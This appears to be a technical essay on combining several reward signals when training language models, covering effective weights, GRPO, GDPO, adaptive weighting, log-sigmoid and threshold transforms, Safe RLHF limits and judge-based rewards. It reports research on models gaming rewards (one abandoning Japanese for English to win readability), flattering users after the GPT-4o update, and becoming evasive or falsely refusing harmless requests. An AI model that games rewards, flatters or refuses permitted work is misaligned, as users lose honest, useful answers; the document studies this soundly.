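$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \mathrm{Cov}\Big(\sum_i w_i r_i,\, R\Big) = \sum_i w_i \,\mathrm{Cov}(r_i, R)$$

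Suppose one signal has a weight of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and a second, uncorrelated signal has a weight of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 2. The first contributes $(0.7 \times 0.5)^2 = 0.1225$ to the variance of the combined reward, and the second contributes $(0.3 \times 2)^2 = 0.36$. The second signal accounts for about 75 percent of the variance, although its weight is less than half as large.

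US states have the same problem when they grade schools on several indicators. NCIEA's *Understanding Nominal and Effective Weights in School Accountability Systems* (2019) warns that the weights states assign often don't reflect each indicator's actual influence on the final score.

Correlation between signals can widen the gap between nominal and effective weights. If the two signals in the example had a correlation of −0.7, the first signal's effective weight would be about −13 percent. Answers with higher rewards would then tend to score lower on that signal, even though it has the larger nominal weight. Correlation also makes the shares partly a matter of convention. *What Differential Weighting of Subsets of Items Does and Does Not Accomplish* (Carlson, 2014) showed that a component's unique contribution to the variance of a total has an unambiguous definition only when the components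 are uncorrelated. The formula above splits the overlap between two signals equally, which is reasonable but not the only option.

Adding a signal also reduces the influence of the existing ones, even if nobody changes their coefficients. A third uncorrelated signal with a weight of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 2 would cut the first signal's share from 25 percent to 15 percent. OpenAI said its main reward signal was weakened in this way when it explained the GPT-4o update that made the model flattering.

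In the medication example, the agreeable answer overtook the candid one once the weight on thumbs-up passed 0.58. Suppose an engineer doubles the thumbs-up scale, so that the scores of 0.9 and 0.4 become 1.8 and 0.8. The agreeable answer now totals $0.47 + 1.8w$ and the candid one $0.76 + 0.8w$, so the tipping weight falls to 0.29. At a weight of 0.3, the candid answer used to win by 0.88 to 0.74. It now loses by 1.00 to 1.01, although the users, the answers and the nominal weights are the same.

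To measure effective weights, a developer should compare answers to the same prompt. A safety score might be 0.95 for every answer to a recipe question and 0.3 for every answer to a hostile question. The score would vary widely across the dataset, but it would never help choose between two answers to the same question.

### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

Many developers now use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, describe the procedure, which has four main steps:

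1. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, often between 4 and 16.
2. The reward function scores each answer.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. The update makes every token of an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, with a limit on how far each update can go.

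With several signals, the usual practice is to add up the weighted scores first, which gives answer $j$ the advantage

$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

Multiplying every weight by ten leaves this advantage unchanged, so only the ratios between the weights matter. But dividing by the standard deviation of the total does not balance the signals within it. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in large groups, the correlation between the advantage and a signal uncorrelated with the others equals that signal's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. In the example with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the correlations are 0.50 and 0.86, and squaring them gives the effective weights of 25 and 75 percent.

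In one experiment, they trained small language models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability scores varied more in training, and GRPO raised them but made the translations less accurate. One Llama model eventually stopped using Japanese characters and answered in simple English, which the readability formula scored at 0.99. In a similar test with Chinese, the share of outputs in the wrong language rose from 14.7 percent to 68.7 percent. When the team normalized each reward separately before adding them, the share fell to 5.6 percent.

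Besides the imbalance, the readability reward had a flaw: it gave English a high score. Without a penalty for output that wasn't Chinese, GPT-4o-mini preferred the ordinary GRPO model's translations to the original model's 33.2 percent of the time, compared with 71.7 percent for separate normalization. After the team added the penalty, those figures rose to 71.5 and 74.0 percent, and ordinary GRPO produced non-Chinese output only 1.2 percent of the time. Separate normalization limited the damage from the flawed reward, but fixing the reward removed most of the difference between the two methods.

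Ichihara and colleagues also tried fixing each reward's mean and standard deviation in advance, using an older dataset. This worked nearly as well as recalculating them for every group, so the main benefit probably comes from putting the rewards on a common scale.

### GRPO's collapse and NVIDIA's alternative

Besides the difficulty of unequal scales, GRPO can erase the difference between doing well on one signal and doing well on two, as Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found in *GDPO*, a paper from NVIDIA. In the paper's simplest case, the policy writes two answers to a prompt, and each answer can earn two rewards, each either 0 or 1, so the answer's total is 0, 1 or 2.

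If two answers have total rewards of 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71. Dividing each answer's distance from the mean by the standard deviation gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the distances and the standard deviation both double, so the advantages stay the same. An answer that satisfies both signals is therefore reinforced no more than an answer that satisfies only one.

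GDPO, the team's alternative, normalizes each signal within the group before adding them up:

$$A_j = \sum_k w_k \,\frac{r_{k,j} - \mathrm{mean}(r_k)}{\mathrm{std}(r_k)}$$

| Total rewards of the two answers | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |

A second normalization across the whole training batch then keeps the advantages from growing as the developer adds signals. Training sometimes failed to converge without it.

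GDPO doesn't recover every distinction that GRPO loses. Suppose the policy writes three answers, two of which earn only the first reward while the third earns only the second. With equal weights, each answer's two normalized scores cancel, so all three advantages are zero, as they are under GRPO. Liu and colleagues, however, list this as a case where GDPO gives nonzero advantages.

The first experiment trained two small Qwen models to call software tools. One reward, either 0 or 1, was for the format of the output, and the other, from −3 to 3, was for the correctness of the call. Averaged over five runs, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 32.8 percent accuracy with GDPO and 30.2 percent with GRPO, and it used the correct format 80.7 percent of the time with GDPO and 76.3 percent with GRPO. The 3-billion-parameter model gained less from GDPO, 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 in format.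 Some of the improvement may come from rescaling alone, since the correctness reward had a range six times as wide as the format reward. Removing the division by the standard deviation also prevents the two-answer collapse, but the smaller model trained that way never learned the format.

In the second experiment, models trained on competition mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. On problems from AIME, a difficult US contest, the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model was 29.8 percent accurate before this training. GRPO lowered its accuracy to 23.1 percent, while GDPO left it at 29.4 percent. The share of answers over the length limit fell from 91.5 percent to 10.8 percent with GRPO and 6.5 percent with GDPO. For the 7-billion-parameter model, however, GRPO was slightly more accurate than GDPO on two of the five benchmarks.

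GDPO also changes what the nominal weights mean. One point on a signal is now worth $w_k / \mathrm{std}(r_k)$, and the standard deviation differs from one group of answers to the next. The trade-off between thumbs-up and safety can therefore vary by prompt even though the weights are fixed. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves that two answers with the same weighted total can get different advantages under this kind of normalization. The paper presents this as a benefit, because the update retains more information about each signal. But a developer who chose the weights to set specific trade-offs would no longer get them. *CorrGRPO* (2026) offers a compromise that keeps the weighted total and its relative weights and changes only the divisor.

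Giving every signal similar influence can also be the wrong goal. Ichihara and colleagues warn that equal coefficients after normalization don't suit cases where priorities differ, as with safety and style, or where some reward models are less reliable. *What Broke & Why* (2026), which includes annotated logs of training runs, reports that none of four GDPO variants beat an existing setup that gave side rewards only when the answer was correct. It attributes this to separate normalization diluting the correctness signal. One run was unstable and another ran out of memory, so the logs are weak evidence against normalization itself. But they show that GDPO doesn't reliably improve results for every mix of signals.

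### Why a smaller weight may change little

Liu and colleagues then tested whether lowering the length weight would make the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model prioritize correctness. They held the correctness weight at 1 and trained with length weights of 1.0, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The first two columns of numbers show the percentage of AIME answers that exceeded the length limit. Before training, 85.6 percent did.

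| Length weight | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, length paid only if correct | GDPO, length paid only if correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 29.2 | 12.3 |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 38.3 | 31.9 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 43.8 | 32.1 |
| 0.25 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 51.2 | 32.8 |

Halving the length weight moved the GRPO figure by 0.2 points and the GDPO figure by 0.6. Even at a quarter of the original weight, more than 95 percent of answers stayed within the limit. Accuracy rose from 50.2 to 53.3 percent with GRPO and from 53.1 to 54.7 with GDPO, but both remained below the 55.4 percent the model scored before training.

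The team's explanation is that models learned to write less first because it is easier than solving harder problems. With equal weights, the length reward came close to its maximum within about 100 of 500 training steps, while correctness initially fell. Once nearly every answer in a group is short, the length reward no longer varies and its effective weight drops to almost zero. By then, however, the policy rarely writes the long answers from which it could learn how much extra reasoning helps.

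The exchange rate probably contributes too. Suppose a short answer to a hard problem is correct 20 percent of the time and a long one 50 percent of the time. With a length weight of 1, the short answer earns an average of 0.2 + 1 = 1.2 and the long one earns 0.5. With a weight of 0.5, the short answer wins by 0.7 to 0.5. With a weight of 0.25, the long answer wins by 0.5 to 0.45. A long answer earns more only if it raises the chance of being correct by more than the length weight, and few problems offer a gain of 50 percentage points.

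*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) reports a similar pattern in experiments where a secondary reward came to dominate. Changing the weights affected when this happened, but not the final result of training.

Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. This encourages short answers only on problems where they are likely enough to be correct. In the hard-problem example, with a length weight of 1, a short answer now gets an average reward of 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, less than the long answer's 0.5. On an easy problem that short answers solve 90 percent of the time and long ones 95 percent, the short answer averages 1.8 and the long one 0.95.

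With this change and a length weight of 1, AIME accuracy under GDPO rose from 53.1 to 57.7 percent, more than two points above the score before training, but the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2 to 12.3 percent. Under GRPO, accuracy rose from 50.2 to 53.3 percent, and 29.2 percent of answers exceeded the limit. The weights also became more useful for controlling the model's behavior. Each cut in the length weight noticeably increased the number of long answers under GRPO, while under GDPO most of the change came when the weight fell from 1.0 to 0.75, and further cuts had little effect on AIME.

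The conditional reward is a priority rule, so the developer has changed the formula as well as a coefficient. The rule was also easy to apply here because a program could check whether each answer was right. For a chatbot, an equivalent rule might count a thumbs-up only if the answer passes a safety check, but it would depend on how well the safety model works.

### Weights that change during training

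If a signal's influence changes as the policy learns, a developer might let the weights change too. In *SAW*, He, Bi and colleagues (2026) propose adjusting the weights automatically, because they are concerned that a signal the policy has nearly mastered contributes mostly noise, which GDPO magnifies. Suppose four answers score 0.90, 1.00, 0.95 and 0.95 on a nearly mastered signal, and 0.4, 0, 0 and 0 on a signal the policy is still learning. The first answer has the highest total, 1.30. But after separate normalization, the tiny differences on the first signal count almost as much as the real difference on the second, and the second answer gets the highest advantage.

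SAW, short for Stage-Aware Dynamic Weighting, measures each signal's coefficient of variation, which is its standard deviation divided by its mean, across every training batch. A signal's weight is its share of the total:

$$w_k = \frac{\mathrm{CV}_k}{\sum_l \mathrm{CV}_l}, \qquad \mathrm{CV}_k = \frac{\mathrm{std}(r_k)}{\mathrm{mean}(r_k)}$$

When the policy learns to score well on a signal, that signal's scores cluster near the top and its weight falls. In a tool-calling run, correctness leveled off after 25 to 30 steps while the format reward was still low, so SAW shifted weight toward format and the model learned the format sooner.

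SAW improved final performance modestly. On a tool-calling benchmark, it raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 32.6 to 33.5 percent with GRPO and from 33.8 to 34.0 percent with GDPO. For a 3-billion-parameter model, it added 0.1 points with GRPO and 1.0 with GDPO. Without SAW, GDPO did slightly worse than GRPO on the larger model, contrary to NVIDIA's result on an earlier version of the benchmark. In a summarization test, SAW raised the total score from 18.2 to 18.8 out of 20 with GRPO, though the same AI judge supplied both the training rewards and the final scores. SAW added less than 3 percent to the time per training step, whereas a method that compares the gradients of the separate rewards added about 160 to 190 percent.

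SAW gives more weight to signals with more relative variation, which is a doubtful rule for safety. Suppose 99 percent of answers pass a safety check and 10 percent would get a thumbs-up. The coefficients of variation are 0.1 and 3, so safety gets about 3 percent of the weight and thumbs-up gets 97. The safety results also vary less in absolute terms, so if the two signals are uncorrelated, safety accounts for only about 0.01 percent of the variance in the reward, compared with 10 percent under equal weights. Yet the 1 percent of answers that fail may be the ones the developer most wants to eliminate. Safety's weight would rise to 10 percent if the pass rate fell to 90 percent, but by then ten times as many answers would be failing.

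A developer can multiply SAW's weights by fixed priority weights. In this example, safety would need a priority weight about 30 times that of thumbs-up just to make the two coefficients equal. The weights also depend on where each scale starts. Adding a positive constant to every safety score doesn't change how answers compare, but it raises the mean and so lowers safety's weight. He and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity to offsets, and they tested SAW with only two rewards at a time.

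Some developers adjust only the less important weights. *What to Edit Next* (2026) describes a system that suggests follow-up edits to images. It uses five separately normalized rewards, but only the weights for length and diversity change during training.

*Quark Medical Alignment* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba's medical chatbot team, tried to equalize the signals' contributions directly. It first put all the rewards on a common scale, using means and standard deviations measured once before training, then adjusted the weights to give every signal an equal share of the average reward. Formatting improved quickly, so its weight fell and the weight on medical reasoning rose sharply before the model could use it. Formatting then got worse, the formatting weight rose again, and the cycle repeated. Honesty scores swung up and down, and use of a rarely needed image search collapsed.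 An equal share of the average was also a questionable target, because a signal can have a high average even if it scores every answer the same.

The replacement multiplied each base weight by three factors. The first raised the weight of signals below a target score, the second raised it when the reward model's confidence in the answers was low, and the third lowered it for signals that overlapped with others. Senior physicians reviewed answers to 100 hard questions and found 9 severe errors with this version and 21 with the equal-contribution version. Tests that removed one factor at a time suggested that the target factor mattered most for honesty, which steadily declined without it.

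*JudgePanel* (2026) describes a similar method for training an AI judge, in which a signal's weight rises when the signal is far from its target. Developers who use such methods set targets instead of weights, or set both, and an unrealistic target can distort training just as a bad weight can. If the target for thumbs-up is 90 percent but users press the button for only 60 percent of even the best answers, the thumbs-up signal will keep its extra weight for the whole run.

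## Ways of combining signals other than a weighted sum

A reward whose weights change during training is still a weighted sum, and there are reasonable answers that a weighted sum will never select. Suppose three answers to the same prompt have these scores:

| | Helpfulness | Safety | Equal-weight average | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful answer | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
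| Safe answer | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Balanced answer | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.20 |

With a weight of $w$ on helpfulness and $1-w$ on safety, the helpful answer gets $0.1 + 0.8w$, the safe answer gets $0.9 - 0.8w$, and the balanced answer gets 0.45 whatever $w$ is. The higher of the first two totals is always at least 0.5, so the balanced answer never wins, even though it lies on the Pareto front because neither of the others beats it on both signals. It scores highest if the signals are combined by taking their minimum or their product.

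On a graph with one signal on each axis, the weights set the slope of a straight line. The weighted sum picks the first answer this line touches as it moves in from the top right. If the front has a dent, the line always touches an answer on one side of the dent first, so no choice of weights picks an answer inside it. The survey *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025) describes this as the main limitation of weighted sums. In one of the simulated environments in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025), a learner that used weighted sums found only the extreme solutions.

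*Harmony Harness* (2026), a paper on automatically improving the software around AI agents, points out that the dent matters only when the objectives conflict. In one of the paper's tests, a single design was best on both objectives. The dent also doesn't matter to a developer who cares only about averages. A policy that gives the helpful answer half the time and the safe answer the other half averages 0.5 on both signals, which is better than the balanced answer's 0.45. The other rules are useful when every answer has to be acceptable, because a person who receives an answer with a safety score of 0.1 doesn't benefit when someone else receives one with a score of 0.9.

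### The minimum and the product

Under a weighted sum, a large enough gain on one signal can make up for any loss on another, and the exchange rate is the same at every level. Taking the minimum allows no compensation, because only the lowest score counts. Multiplying the scores allows proportional compensation, so doubling one score offsets halving another. As a score approaches zero, the gain needed elsewhere grows without limit, and nothing makes up for a score of exactly zero.

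Ranking answers by their lowest score, so that a high score can't compensate for a low one, isn't necessarily the cautious choice. In the medication example, the agreeable answer's lowest score is 0.4, on safety, and the candid answer's is also 0.4, on thumbs-up. The rule therefore ranks them equally, which treats the candid answer's unpopularity as just as serious as the agreeable answer's danger. The product of all three scores is higher for the candid answer, at 0.25 compared with 0.18.

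Neither rule has visible weights, but something else does the same job. For the minimum, it is the way the scales line up. Adding 0.1 to every thumbs-up score wouldn't affect any comparison under a weighted sum. Under the minimum, it would raise the candid answer to 0.5 and leave the agreeable one at 0.4. For the product, exponents play the role of weights, as taking logarithms shows:

$$\log\left(r_1^{a}\, r_2^{b}\right) = a \log r_1 + b \log r_2$$

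A weighted product of scores ranks responses in the same order as a weighted sum of the scores' logarithms. The product needs scores with a meaningful zero, which Bradley-Terry scores lack. Two bad scores of −2 and −3 would multiply to 6, more than the 4 from two good scores of 2 and 2.

A more general version of the minimum, the Tchebycheff rule, brings the weights back openly. The developer names an ideal score $z_k$ for each signal and picks the answer whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest:

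$$\min_y \; \max_k \; \lambda_k \left(z_k - r_k(x,y)\right)$$

In the three-answer example, with an ideal of 1 on both signals, the balanced answer wins when helpfulness has between 38 and 62 percent of the weight, and one of the lopsided answers wins otherwise. The right weights can in principle reach any point on the front, but the learner that used this rule in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* didn't find every solution, though it found several more than the weighted sum did.

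The rule also has a sharp corner wherever a different signal becomes the worst, which slows down methods that need a smooth function. The corner is less of a problem in reinforcement learning, which needs only the value of the reward, but improving any signal other than the worst still earns nothing. In *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a set of resource-allocation tests, a smoothed version of the rule gave the most robust results on highly non-convex Pareto fronts. The ideal scores weren't known in advance, so the learner had to keep estimating them during training.

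### The log-sigmoid rule

The product makes most sense when the scores are probabilities. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, show how to get there from Bradley-Terry scores. They begin by defining an answer as good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference answer. If the reference answer has the score $c$, the Bradley-Terry model gives

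$$P(\text{good} \mid x, y) = \sigma\left(r(x,y) - c(x)\right)$$

Subtracting $c$ also removes the arbitrary constant in Bradley-Terry scores. The goal of training is then a policy that writes what the starting model would write if all its answers were good. By Bayes' rule, that means multiplying each answer's original probability by the probability that it is good:

$$\pi_{\text{target}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, P(\text{good} \mid x,y)^{1/\beta}$$

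The exponent lets the developer control how strongly training favors good answers. A policy that perfectly maximizes a reward $u$ minus a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$ has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{u(x,y)/\beta}$$

The two expressions match when $u$ is the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good. With several signals, the answer should be good on every count. If the judgments are independent, the probability of that is the product of the separate probabilities, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

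$$u(x,y) = \sum_i \log \sigma\left(r_i(x,y) - c_i(x)\right)$$

The developer therefore centers each score on a reference answer, applies the log-sigmoid function, and adds up the results.

Suppose a balanced answer has a 90 percent chance of beating the reference on each of two signals, while a lopsided answer has a 45 percent chance on one and a 99 percent chance on the other. A centered Bradley-Terry score is the logarithm of the odds, so the raw scores are 2.20 and 2.20 for the balanced answer and −0.20 and 4.60 for the lopsided one. Each pair adds up to 4.39, so training on the raw sum favors neither answer. After the transformation, the comparison is between 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the balanced answer and 0.45 × 0.99 = 0.45 for the lopsided one. With $\beta = 1$, training multiplies the balanced answer's odds against the lopsided one by about 1.8.

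The difference comes from diminishing returns. The slope of $\log \sigma(r - c)$ equals the probability that the reference answer would win. For the lopsided answer, that probability is 0.55 on the weak signal and 0.01 on the strong one, so a small improvement on the weak signal raises the transformed score 55 times as much as the same improvement on the strong one. Raising an answer's chance of beating the reference from 99 to 99.9 percent multiplies its relative probability by about 10 under the raw score and by 1.01 under the transformed one. A reward model probably can't reliably tell two such answers apart anyway.

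The reference answer replaces the weight in setting how much each goal counts. If the standard for safety is low, answers easily exceed it, and then safety adds little to the reward and training concentrates on helpfulness. When training for harmlessness alone, Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference. For helpfulness alone, they had the starting model write 64 answers per prompt and used an estimate of the score that 85 percent of them fell below. They lowered the helpfulness standard when training for both, because it is harder to exceed two standards at once.

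They tested the rule by training a small version of Google's PaLM 2 on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. An answer counted as a win if it beat the starting model's median answer on both signals. The log-sigmoid rule won more often than the best of nine weighted sums, both in reinforcement learning and in best-of-n selection with up to 191 answers. When the policy stayed close to the starting model, there was little reward hacking to prevent, so the rule's advantage in those cases probably came from requiring both qualities. But the test suited the rule, because a win also required both. A developer willing to accept more harm in exchange for more helpfulness would have scored the answers differently.

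### When the judgments aren't independent

The independence assumption is that, for any given answer, people who judge it helpful are no more or less likely than others to judge it safe. Helpful answers can still be less safe in general. The assumption seems doubtful for the medication question, where someone who distrusts doctors may find the agreeable answer both helpful and safe.

Separate scores can't reveal how far the judgments overlap. If an answer is good on the two signals with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the probability that it is good on both can lie anywhere in the range

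$$\max(0,\, p+q-1) \;\le\; P(\text{both}) \;\le\; \min(p, q)$$

At the upper end, everyone who approves on the stricter signal also approves on the other, so the minimum is the right rule. The product is right only when the two signals are independent, a case between the two extremes.

The error can reverse a ranking. Suppose one answer has a 60 percent chance of approval on each of two signals, and the same people approve on both. Another has a 70 percent chance on each, but the approvals overlap as little as possible. The first answer is approved on both signals 60 percent of the time and the second only 40 percent, yet the log-sigmoid rule scores the second higher, by 0.49 to 0.36.

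Near-duplicate signals cause a related problem. If a developer includes both thumbs-up and hearts, and the same users give both, the formula counts their approval twice. A joint model that predicts whether an answer earns every approval is again the remedy for both problems.

### A threshold with diminishing returns

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, reach a similar shape from economics. The Inada conditions describe a consumer for whom the first loaf of bread is vital and each further loaf matters less. The team applies this idea to rewards with a formula that changes at a threshold $\tau$:

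$$T(r) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{(r - \tau + 1)^{1-\gamma} - 1}{1-\gamma} & \text{if } r > \tau \\[2ex] \rho\,(r - \tau) & \text{if } r \le \tau \end{cases}$$

The threshold $\tau$ marks a satisfactory score. Below it, each missing point lowers the reward by $\rho$. Above it, each extra point adds less than the one before, and $\gamma$ controls how quickly the increases shrink. When $\gamma$ is 1, the upper part becomes $\log(r - \tau + 1)$. A gain in one score can still make up for a loss in another, but the gain needed depends on where each score is relative to the threshold.

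The best settings in the team's search were $\tau = 0$, $\rho = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$. With these, raising a score from −1 to 0 is worth 2 points, raising it from 0 to 1 is worth 0.69, and raising it from 1 to 2 is worth 0.41. These three parameters replace the weight, so the developer has more to choose.

The test used Gemma 2B, a small open-weight model from Google. The team trained one policy on the sum of the transformed harmlessness reward and the ordinary helpfulness reward, and another on the plain sum of the two original rewards. A larger Gemma model judged the answers. Excluding ties, the policy trained with the transformed reward won 75 percent of the comparisons on harmlessness and 52 percent on helpfulness. More than half of the harmlessness comparisons were ties.

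The team then removed one part of the formula at a time:

| Version | Harmlessness win rate | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full formula | 75% | 52% |
| No extra penalty below the threshold ($\rho = 1$) | 88% | 7% |
| No diminishing returns above it ($\gamma = 0$) | 65% | 60% |

Without the extra penalty, the policy became evasive and its helpfulness fell sharply. This is surprising because lowering $\rho$ weakens the harmlessness reward, which should have discouraged evasive answers. The high harmlessness figure also covers few cases, since 82 percent of those comparisons were ties.

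Removing the diminishing returns hurt results less, and the full formula isn't obviously better than that simpler version, since it gains 10 points on harmlessness but loses 8 on helpfulness. Maura-Rivero and colleagues chose their settings by maximizing the average of the two win rates, so their choice still relied on an equal-weight sum. The baseline was also weak. It gave both rewards a weight of 1, and the resulting policy answered a question about hot dog toppings with a disclaimer that it wasn't a doctor. A plain sum with a weight of 2 on harmlessness would have been a fairer comparison, because the formula reduces to that sum for scores below zero.

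### Limits instead of weights

A developer may find it easier to say how much harm is acceptable than how much helpfulness a unit of harm is worth. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, built a training method around such a limit. Annotators ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and also labeled each one safe or unsafe. From the harmlessness data, the team trained a cost model whose score $C$ is positive for unsafe answers and negative for safe ones. The policy then solves

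$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d \le 0$$

where $R$ is the helpfulness score and a larger $d$ makes the limit stricter. The usual way to solve such a problem is with a Lagrange multiplier, a number $\lambda$ that puts a price on cost. The policy trains on the reward $R - \lambda C$. While the average cost is above the limit, $\lambda$ rises, and once the cost is below it, $\lambda$ falls, though never below zero.

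At any moment, the policy therefore trains on a weighted sum. If $\lambda$ is 2, an answer that adds one unit of measured harm must add more than two units of helpfulness to earn a higher reward. The developer chooses the limit on average harm, and training finds the $\lambda$ that meets it. $\lambda$ keeps rising while the average is above the limit, but the method places no value on reducing harm further once the average is below it.

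Dai and colleagues compared this with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4 still judged the answers from the model trained with the moving multiplier to be better. Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers on the team's test prompts fell from 53.08 percent to 2.45 percent, and human raters also found the final model more helpful. Each round added new human ratings, and the later rounds added prompts from people trying to provoke harmful answers, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the limit.

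Because the limit applies to the average cost, a very safe answer to one person can offset a harmful answer to another. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. If two answers have costs of −10 and 5, their average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero even though the second answer is unsafe. Dai and colleagues originally wanted every answer to meet the limit, but settled for the average because a guarantee for every possible answer is hard to train for.

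Peng and colleagues count only the positive costs, replacing $C$ with $\max(C, 0)$. The two answers then have costs of 0 and 5, and their average of 2.5 exceeds the limit. In one experiment, they started with a model that already met the ordinary limit on average cost, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Training with that limit therefore made the model no safer, but training with the limit on the average of $\max(C, 0)$ reduced the number of unsafe answers.

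Later methods tighten the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that the original method doesn't guarantee that the finished model meets even the average limit, and adds a test to ensure with high probability that it does. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs, so that high costs must be less likely than under a reference model. This helps with rare but severe harms, which barely change an average, but the model's safety then depends partly on the reference model.

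### Strict priority and Meta's judges

Under a strict priority order, the developer compares answers on the most important signal first and looks at the next one only to break ties. No gain on a lower signal can make up for any loss on a higher one. This is too strict when scores are continuous. If safety ranked first, a useless answer scoring 0.901 on safety would beat a helpful one scoring 0.900, and helpfulness would almost never count.

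The practical version of a strict order turns the top signal into a pass or a fail. The pass mark then takes the place of the weight, because it determines which differences in safety the rule ignores. Peng and colleagues' method comes close to this, since it trains only on helpfulness when an answer is already safe. So does NVIDIA's rule of giving the length reward only to correct answers. A weighted sum can also reproduce a strict order. If safety is 0 or 1 and helpfulness lies between 0 and 1, any weight above 1 on safety ranks every safe answer above every unsafe one.

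Meta used pass-or-fail checks on a larger scale. Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Perfect Blend*, sorted prompts into five tasks: general chat, instruction following, math and code, engagement, and harmful requests. Each task had its own reward model and its own set of judges, though some tasks shared a reward model. The judges were programs or language models that checked for false refusals, factual errors, wrong answers and other faults. The team called this a Mixture of Judges. In one version of the method, the reward was

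$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} \sigma\left(r(x,y) - r(x,\bar y)\right) & \text{if the answer passes every judge} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\bar y$ is a baseline answer to the same prompt. The upper line is the probability of beating the baseline, much as in the log-sigmoid rule. Since it is always above zero, every answer that passes outranks every answer that fails.

The priority is less strict during training, because the policy learns from averages. Suppose one style of answer passes half the time and has a reward of 0.9 when it does, while a more careful style always passes and has a reward of 0.4. The riskier style averages 0.45, so training favors it. Every failure also gets the same reward, whether the answer is slightly inaccurate or dangerous.

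The team trained Llama 3 70B in three ways that used the judges differently. The first was a policy gradient, which makes failing answers less likely. The second trained only on the best passing answer to each prompt. The third trained on pairs of answers, one good and passing, the other bad and failing. For comparison, the team used the standard algorithm PPO with no judges and a single reward model trained on all the data.

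| Training method | Safety violations | False refusals | HumanEval coding problems solved | Predicted engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3% | 16% | 15% | 0.59 |
| PPO, single reward model | 3% | 12% | 0.6% | 0.81 |
| Judges, policy gradient | 5% | 4% | 76% | 0.81 |
| Judges, best passing answer | 2% | 12% | 70% | 0.72 |
| Judges, pairs | 1% | 24% | 57% | 0.79 |

The judges made a clear difference in coding, where a program can run the code to check whether it works. PPO's score collapsed when the model had to solve problems without examples. When Xu and colleagues removed the judges from the policy-gradient version, its score on such problems also began to fall after about 180 training steps.

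Safety was still a tradeoff, since the version with the fewest violations also refused the most harmless requests, and the version with the fewest refusals had the most violations. The engagement figures call for some caution because one model, which predicted users' likes and dislikes, both supplied the labels for the engagement reward model and graded the results.

Sorting the prompts doesn't remove the weights, as in Meta's experiments with hearts. The algorithm computes an update for each task, then adds the updates, weighted by coefficients the developer set in advance.

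### Leaving the weights to the user

All of these rules fix the tradeoff before anyone uses the model. Some researchers instead train the model so that users can set the weights afterward. One approach, Rewarded Soups, trains a separate expert model for each signal, starting from the same model, and then averages the experts' parameters:

$$\theta = \sum_i w_i\, \theta_i$$

Changing the signals' weights only requires averaging the expert models again. But experts trained on conflicting signals can drift so far apart that the averaged model does badly on all of them. *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (Ghari, Sciabola and Wang, 2025) describes this problem and proposes merging the experts every few steps, then continuing training from the merged model. Merging after every step is equivalent to training on the weighted sum, and merging once at the end gives Rewarded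 Soups. But if the merges use one set of weights throughout, a user who wants different weights needs another training run.

*Which Preferences to Train On?* proposes MAESTRO, a method that puts the weights in the prompt. A request might begin "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." During training, the algorithm draws a set of weights at random, writes them into the prompt, and rewards the answer with the weighted sum they specify, so the policy learns to follow whatever weights the prompt contains.

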